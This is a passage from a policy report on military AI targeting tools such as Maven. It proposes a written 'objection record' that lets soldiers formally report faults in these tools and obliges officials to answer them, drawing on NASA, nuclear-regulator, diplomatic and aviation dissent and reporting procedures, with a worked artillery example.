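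NATO members agreed to buy Maven from Palantir without asking for rival bids. A representative of NATO's military headquarters told Rozouvan (*NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*) that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member countries. That is a decent argument for skipping some of the usual steps, but it would be stronger if those countries had published how often Maven was wrong. Without a rival product, NATO also had nothing to compare Maven with.

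Headquarters in Belgium and the Netherlands installed the Maven Smart System soon after the purchase. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Vice Admiral Morley told Janes once it was in place there. He wanted clear constraints and care over how data goes in and comes out, but like Admiral Bradley in Tampa, he was not asking anyone to stop. In August, five months after the purchase, staff at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which runs the alliance's largest exercises, were learning to use the system, the centre reported in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025).

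NATO adopted six principles for responsible AI in 2021. They require AI to be lawful, accountable, explainable, reliable, free of unwanted bias as far as possible, and governable, which includes being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. An officer at a NATO headquarters can cite these principles, but applying them requires a way to test systems, and NATO's review board was still developing a certification standard in November 2024, according to JSP 936. NATO bought Maven four months later, and it is unclear whether anyone had measured it against a finished standard by then.

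In NATO, member governments are in the strongest position to object because the alliance decides by consensus. An individual officer has two chains of command, and it may be that neither resolves the officer's objection. A British major working for a NATO commander, for example, remains under British rules. If the major distrusts a target proposed by Maven, he or she could take the problem to a RAISO in London, who has no authority over NATO's software. The major could at least refuse to use British weapons on that target, with London's support.

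### China: doubts in military journals

The Chinese military belongs to the Communist Party, and the party's Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping, sets its direction. The leadership wants what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps with everything from supply to command. No legislature or court can delay a program against the leadership's wishes, and suppliers are unlikely to sue.

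Chinese defense experts write about the risks of military AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of their Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The experts worried about problems an American tester would recognize: poor military data, too little testing, networks an enemy could attack, and AI that commanders can't trust because they can't follow its reasoning.

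These articles are weak evidence about what happens inside a unit. They discuss AI in general rather than specific failures of named systems, and authors may stress a problem because they want money to solve it. Most of the articles were also written before chatbots became common in offices. The articles do show that the party tolerates such technical criticism, probably because it helps the military improve without challenging the party's control.

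The criticism may not lead to any action. Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army officer who reads the Chinese military press, has documented years of official complaints that some commanders can't judge a situation or make decisions. Leaders who share this concern may find AI advice attractive, and they may see an officer's distrust of it as a sign of the same indecision.

### Does local choice, a named officer or central command help most?

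Suppose all these forces use software that keeps mistaking farm trailers for rocket launchers. A Ukrainian drone team that notices can switch to another product the same week. A British team can report the fault to a RAISO, who has personally accepted the risk and must ensure the software is withdrawn if the fault is serious enough. A Chinese officer depends on a superior to pass the report up, and that superior may depend on another, but if the report reaches the top, one order could remove the software everywhere.

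For cheap equipment that users can replace, local choice probably gives an objection the most effect. It is quick, and the objector doesn't have to win an argument. It works less well for software that everybody shares, such as DELTA or Maven, and for harm to people who aren't using it. An operator will get rid of a drone that crashes, but a target list with the wrong man on it may cause its user no trouble, so users' choices would not have corrected Lavender.

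Named responsibility looks more promising for shared targeting software, if the named officer has experts, time and the power to stop it. Britain names an officer who has a duty to accept the risk, but it is short of experts. Under central command, an objection has the widest effect when the leader agrees with it and hardly any when the leader doesn't. The Israeli case suggests what happens when commanders mainly want more targets.

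This ranking is a judgment based on thin evidence. Reports of Ukrainian successes come largely from combatants and vendors, the British results come from organizations assessing their own work, and the Israeli error rate comes from anonymous officers whom the army contradicts. The five forces also face different enemies with different equipment, so nobody can attribute a difference in results to the rules alone. None of the five has published a count of safety objections with the outcome of each.

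## How could objections be recorded and answered?

The analyst who noticed changes at the site in Minab, the Patriot testers and the sailors who worked with the Navy's drone boats all put their observations in writing. As far as is publicly known, nobody had to reply to any of them by a set date. An objection record would create that duty. It is a written entry that states a safety objection, who must answer it, the answer and the reasons for it. The Pentagon already keeps similar records of hazards that its safety engineers find, and several civilian agencies have procedures for staff who think a decision is dangerous or wrong.

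### Who may accept a hazard

Engineers follow the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, to find hazards in a system, reduce them, and get an official to accept the remaining risk. They grade each hazard by how bad and how likely the accident would be.

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
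| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic accident kills or permanently disables someone, or costs at least $10 million. A critical one causes a permanent partial disability, puts at least three people in the hospital, or costs at least $1 million. A marginal one causes someone to miss a day of work. An appendix suggests numbers for likelihood. "Frequent" means at least a 1 in 10 chance over the life of the item, "occasional" means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and "remote" goes down to 1 in a million. A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist.

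The program manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go one level up, to the program executive officer, whose job now belongs to the portfolio acquisition executive. High risks go to the service's top acquisition official. The program must get the risk accepted before it exposes anyone to the hazard, including participants in a test or demonstration.

For serious and high risks, a "user representative" must also formally agree beforehand. According to an Air Force briefing published by the defense industry's association (NDIA, 2015), this rule exists so that the people who operate and maintain a system can prevent the acceptance of a risk they find unacceptable. On paper, this gives operators a veto, and the Pentagon had the rule long before chatbots became a concern.

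In practice, the user representative is a command or agency, at a level equal to the official who accepts the risk. For a high risk, that means a senior general or civilian, who may never hear from the sergeant with the faulty tablet. The 2012 text also relies on the Joint Staff's old requirements process to name the user representative when a system enters service. The Pentagon has been dismantling that process since 2025, so someone needs to decide who now holds the veto.

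The standard has other gaps. It defines an acceptable risk as one the responsible official is willing to accept, so it sets no limit on how much risk an official may accept. It applies to a supplier only if the contract includes it, and a contract made quickly for a commercial AI model might leave it out. The standard is also the department's own rule, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of it.

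### The current edition and AI

The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is the 2012 edition with a few amendments, is still in force. A catalog copy from June 2026 lists it as active and most current.

Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the 2023 amendment added a definition of civilian harm to the standard and made reducing that harm one of the standard's aims. The plan behind the amendment asked for features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. A safety engineer can therefore now cite the standard when a tool's error would hurt civilians but no Americans.

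The amendment did not address AI. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, quotes the cover letter of a new edition that Air Force staff drafted in 2021. The letter calls the existing guidance on AI and machine learning "woefully lacking". The drafters pointed out that analysts had always assumed that software was deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Green also lists causes of failure that an engineer trained on older software may not think to look for, such as mislabeled training data and rare situations absent from the data.

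The standard grades software by how much control it has. Software that can cause an accident before anyone has time to step in gets the most checking, including an analysis of its code. Software that only informs an operator's decision counts as "influential" and gets less. A targeting tool would probably count as influential, since a person formally decides. If the program skips the prescribed checks on influential software that could kill someone, the standard rates the risk as medium, and the program manager can accept it alone. That is reasonable when an operator can compare a display with the view through a window, but not when an officer approves a target list in seconds.

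The Pentagon knows the standard needs revision. It looked at 31 possible non-government replacements and found only one worth a full evaluation. That one failed, partly because it didn't require approval before people were exposed to a hazard. By October 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*), but a new edition still needed a recommendation and a vote. In September 2025, the Department of Defense still listed the update as the group's task. The cover letter is now more than five years old, and Hegseth wants new AI models in use within 30 days.

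### How NASA handles formal dissent

NASA created its procedure for dissenting opinions after losing a second space shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Engineers had wanted pictures of the shuttle's damaged wing, but managers did not obtain them. NASA acknowledges in its *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* that dissenting views had sometimes failed to reach the right decision makers.

A dissent goes through the following steps, according to Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a talk at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center:

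1. An engineer disagrees with a decision and thinks it could do real harm. She tells a senior specialist known as a technical authority, or her own branch head.
2. The technical authority tries to settle the matter within the project and explains her reasons to the project manager.
3. If that fails, both sides agree on what exactly they disagree about. Each sets out the risks as it sees them, and a manager decides.
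4. If she still disagrees, she can take the matter up one level at a time, as far as the head of NASA.
5. The technical authority makes sure that the outcome is documented.

Under an earlier version, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, the two sides wrote a joint memo. The manager wrote the decision on it, gave the dissenter a copy and put it in the project's record. In an emergency, the two sides could present the case orally, but the manager still had to document the decision. An engineer and a manager who have to describe their disagreement together may discover that they were arguing about different things.

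NASA forbids retribution against people who object. It also funds its technical authorities separately from the projects they oversee, so a project manager can't cut the budget of a specialist who objects. NASA (2023) requires these authorities to agree before anyone accepts a safety risk, and the people whose own safety is at risk must also formally agree. Those people, such as astronauts, are much closer to the hazard than the Pentagon's user representative is.

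NASA has no fixed deadline for replying to a dissent, but it is trying to make decisions faster, or raise what it calls "decision velocity". Hyde and colleagues present dissent as a way to help. They describe "churn", in which people keep arguing about a decision but nobody files a dissent that would settle it. Most often, the argument continues after a manager has accepted a risk. A formal dissent forces an answer, which lets everyone get back to work.

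Leaders can hear an objection and still overrule it. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the foam on its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and launched anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery came home safely. That doesn't prove Griffin was right, but he knew the risk he was accepting, unlike the commander who approved the Minab target.

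### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, lets its staff file a "differing professional opinion". An employee first discusses the matter informally with managers and then submits it in writing. A panel of three, one chosen from a list the employee suggests, examines the technical question and reports to a senior official, who decides in writing. The employee can appeal to the agency's top career manager.

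The agency forbids retaliation and aims to close each case in about four months. It can then publish the file, with sensitive details removed, if the employee wants that.

Michael Peck's case shows that this procedure is valuable but slow. In July 2013 Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should not run until its owner proved that vital equipment could survive an earthquake on nearby faults. A panel studied his argument, and the agency rejected it in May 2014 and again on appeal that September. Peck got a long, reasoned answer that outside experts could read and criticize, but it took about ten months instead of four, and the plant ran the whole time. A targeting tool might receive ten new models in that time.

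### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have been able to send formal dissents to the secretary of state since 1971. The secretary's policy planning staff must acknowledge a message within two working days and should normally give a full reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals, and anyone who retaliates can face discipline. The messages are confidential, and only a few senior people are supposed to see them.

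On July 13, 2021, about two dozen diplomats used the channel to warn that Kabul could fall soon after American troops left. It fell on August 15. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had read the message and responded to it, but the deadline of 30 working days would have allowed a reply as late as August 24, nine days after the city fell. The military should set its deadline for replies by how soon someone could get hurt.

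Formal protections for dissenters have limits too. When around 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, his spokesman suggested that they accept the policy or leave. Confidentiality also led to a dispute with Congress over the Kabul message. The department argued that handing it over would discourage future dissenters, and members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee waited nearly two years to read a redacted copy.

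POGO's *Stifling Dissent* (2020) distinguishes channels that report a dissent to leaders from channels that investigate it and reach a conclusion. The State Department's channel reports dissents, which suits policy disagreements. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission try to resolve them, which is appropriate because the questions they raise usually have answers. The question of whether a tool puts targets in the right place usually has an answer too. POGO looked at dissent channels across the government and found few public cases in which a dissent had changed anything. This is discouraging, though some successes may have stayed private.

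### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 an airliner's crew misunderstood an instruction for the approach to Washington and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

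The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to pass on such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots didn't want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Analysts read each report, remove the names and put many of the reports in a public database. If they see an urgent danger, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

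A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Removing names from reports protects people better than a rule against retaliation, which someone has to enforce afterwards. The reporting system has collected more than two million reports, but its analysts can't order anyone to fix anything, and the pilot gets no ruling on whether the warning was right.

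| Procedure | Who answers | Deadline | Protection | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA formal dissent | A manager, then higher ones on appeal | None fixed | Rule against retribution | Decision goes in the project's record |
| Nuclear regulator | A senior official, after a panel reports | About four months, often a target only | Rule against retaliation | File can become public with the employee's consent |
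| Dissent Channel | Policy planning staff | Normally 30–60 working days | Rule against reprisals | Few readers |
| Aviation reports | Nobody in particular | None for a fix | Name removed, limited immunity | Public without names |

None of these agencies can order its staff into combat, and a NASA engineer can resign without facing a court-martial. The military would therefore have to combine the parts that suit it. NASA's written reply from someone with authority and the aviation system's way of hiding names are both worth copying. Recording an objection should also place a temporary limit on the tool's use, because a soldier may have to use it again that afternoon.

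### An artillery officer's objection

Suppose an artillery captain has a tool that finds targets in drone video and calculates their coordinates. She gets suspicious when a shell lands well away from a practice target. Over nine days, her team checks 60 of the tool's positions against laser measurements. Nine are more than 100 meters off, and all nine come from the 20 cases in which the drone filmed the ground at a shallow angle.

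One possible reason is that the tool has the wrong height for the ground. If the height is off by h and the camera points at an angle a below the horizontal, the position will be off by about h/tan(a). A height error of 20 meters shifts the calculated position by about 12 meters at 60 degrees and 113 meters at 10 degrees. The captain doesn't need to know this, as long as she writes down enough for an engineer to work it out.

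| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| System and version | Targeting tool 4.2, with the model installed on May 3 |
| Fault | Places some targets more than 100 meters from their true position |
| Evidence | 9 errors in 60 checks, all among 20 checks with a shallow camera angle, with video and logs attached |
| Severity | Catastrophic, because a shell could kill troops or civilians. Provisional risk: high |
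| Interim limit | No firing on positions from shallow-angle video without a second source. All other use continues |
| Who must answer | The program manager within 3 days on the limit, and the official who can accept the risk within 14 days on the fault |
| Signed reply | Accepted, accepted in part or rejected, with reasons, the test behind them and a name |
| Escalation | If nobody replies in time, the limit stays and the record goes to the next official up |
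| Reopening | Any new model, camera or terrain data, or a similar report from another unit |

The captain's battalion commander can impose the limit the same day for the battalion's own guns. The program manager then decides whether every other unit with version 4.2 needs it too. If the battalion comes under attack and has no second source, the commander can set the limit aside and record why. The captain must still obey lawful orders throughout.

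The grade depends on how many fire missions are counted. Suppose 15 percent of positions are wrong, as in her checks, and only one wrong position in 500 leads to the death of someone who was not the target, since most stray shells hit empty ground. The risk per mission is then 0.0003, which is "remote" and makes a catastrophic hazard serious. Over 1,000 missions, the chance of at least one such death is about 26 percent (1 − 0.9997^1000), which is "frequent" and makes the hazard high. The standard's suggested numbers are for the life of an item, so it seems right to count all the missions the Army expects to fire with the version. A program manager who counts one mission at a time would send the record to a lower official.

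Suppose the supplier finds the mistake in the terrain data. The reply might be that the objection is accepted, a repair is due in version 4.3, and the limit stays until a retest. The retest can be short if it repeats the conditions that produced the error. If the fault still affected 45 percent of shallow-angle positions, the chance of getting 20 correct ones in a row would be less than 1 in 100,000. Twenty checks with the camera pointing almost straight down would not show whether the repair had worked.

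The reopening rule matters because a new model can bring back an old fault. Staff should repeat the captain's 20 checks automatically for each new version, whether or not she still works there.

Hegseth has already accepted the principle behind the signed reply, since officials must justify refusing to share data or approve a counter-drone request. The objection record would apply the same rule to an official who rejects a warning. It would also name the person responsible, whereas Kane and Chaudhry note that Trump did not assign the assurance work to any office in his June memorandum.

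A sergeant whose commander doesn't want to hear about the fault should have another way to report it. An office outside the chain of command could take the report, confirm that the sender uses the tool, remove the name and open the record. This would add to the legal protection that whistleblowers already have. Removing the name won't always hide the sender, because if only one battery in the Army has version 4.2, everybody will know who complained.

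### Attaching the record to AI registries

A recorded objection helps the next unit only if that unit can find it. Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains much of the Air Force's equipment, is building a registry called CLARA that could also hold objections. ExecutiveGov reports that, under a plan dated September 1, 2026, the command will log every use of AI there over about six months. It will also set up a governance board that meets monthly.

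If each entry in CLARA included open and closed objections, a unit about to adopt a tool could quickly see that version 4.2 had trouble with shallow angles. The monthly board could start with the records past their deadline. The command plans to capture lessons learned, but only in the last of four phases, and it must meet each phase's criteria before beginning the next. It would be better to collect objections from the start, when people are still discovering how the tools fail.

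GAO found in April 2026 that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, so officials mostly had not collected them. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and the agency kept using the vendor for another 12 months. Colleagues in another state could have relied on the same model without knowing about the problem. The agency had retired the tool by February 2026.

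Maven's managers learned from early contracts whose requirements were too unclear for them to hold suppliers to account for weekly deliveries, and they later added measures of how well the models performed. The Pentagon agreed with a GAO recommendation to require officials to collect such lessons and submit them to a shared repository run by the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency.

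GAO was thinking mainly of contracts, but an objection often leads to a lesson. The captain's record stays in a military registry, because an enemy would want to know when the tool misses. The repository gets a lesson any buyer can use, which is that buyers should require suppliers to report accuracy separately for each camera angle. Keeping the record and the lesson separate is especially useful for the Pentagon, which doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI as most agencies do. GAO chose its military examples from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

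### Telling Congress about waivers

If the Barrier Removal Board waived the test that would have caught the captain's fault, Hegseth's January memo wouldn't require the board to tell Congress. The defense act for fiscal 2026 does require notice of waivers under the directive on autonomous weapons, but that requirement doesn't cover a tool that proposes targets to an officer, because such a tool isn't an autonomous weapon.

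A short clause in a defense act could require the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of waiving a requirement for testing, certification or security. The notice would include the name of the system, the requirement waived, the reason, any open objections rated serious or high, and the waiver's end date. Details could go in a classified annex. Congress couldn't block the waiver in time, but it could ask questions or withhold money. Board members might also read the objections more carefully if they had to attach them to the notice.

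The AI assessment team required by the fiscal 2026 act could add an objection record to its common method without a new law. The fiscal 2027 act was still being negotiated at the start of December 2026. Of the known proposals, the two closest to this subject do not require a reply to a captain who objects. One would give Congress the Minab report, and the other would settle who oversees operational testing for autonomous warfare.

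### Delay, trivial complaints, secrets and paperwork

The captain's limit causes delay, the usual complaint about records, but only for missions that rely on shallow-angle video. If her brigade fires 30 missions a day, a third of them rely on such video, and checking a second source takes four minutes, the limit adds 40 minutes of work a day across the whole brigade. A four-minute delay can matter a great deal when the target is a launcher about to drive away, so the commander needs the power to set the limit aside. A broad limit such as "stop using the tool" would be much more disruptive and should need stronger evidence.

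Trivial complaints are a bigger problem for chatbots. If one in a thousand of GenAI.mil's two million users filed a record each month, somebody would have to answer 2,000 of them, most about a slow login or a bad summary. So a formal record should require the system's version, some evidence and a plausible way for someone to get hurt or for an enemy to get into the system. Everything else can go to the help desk. Staff should merge duplicates but keep the count, since it matters if ten units have the same complaint. The evidence rule shouldn't be too strict, or the military will repeat the shuttle managers' mistake of expecting proof from the people with the least data.

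Records could also leak, as Gabriele Chiulli's memo on the Army's network did. A searchable list of weaknesses in American targeting software would be very useful to China. The military already protects similar lists, such as those of unrepaired flaws in its networks, by limiting who can open the details. A unit that uses the tool needs to see the fault and the limit, but not the name of the person who reported it or the code that caused it. Too much secrecy can also keep records from people who need them. The 2019 remarks about Minab were in a system that targeting staff didn't use.

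The hardest criticism to answer is that the record would become a formality. Officers who pretended to finish their annual training could also sign "rejected, risk acceptable" on objections they hadn't considered. Britain's named risk owners face a similar temptation when they have too few experts. Keeping the form to one page would help a little. It would help more if an outside office picked 20 closed records every quarter and repeated the tests to see whether the faults were gone. The Pentagon could also publish how many objections it received, how many it answered on time and how many led to a change in a system, none of which would help an enemy find a weakness.

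Even that takes staff, and the Pentagon's test office has lost most of its people. A small program could start with only targeting tools, where a mistake can kill someone and the captain's 60 checks took a few soldiers nine days. If a year of records led to no repairs or tighter limits, the Pentagon would have good reason to drop the form or find out who was signing it.
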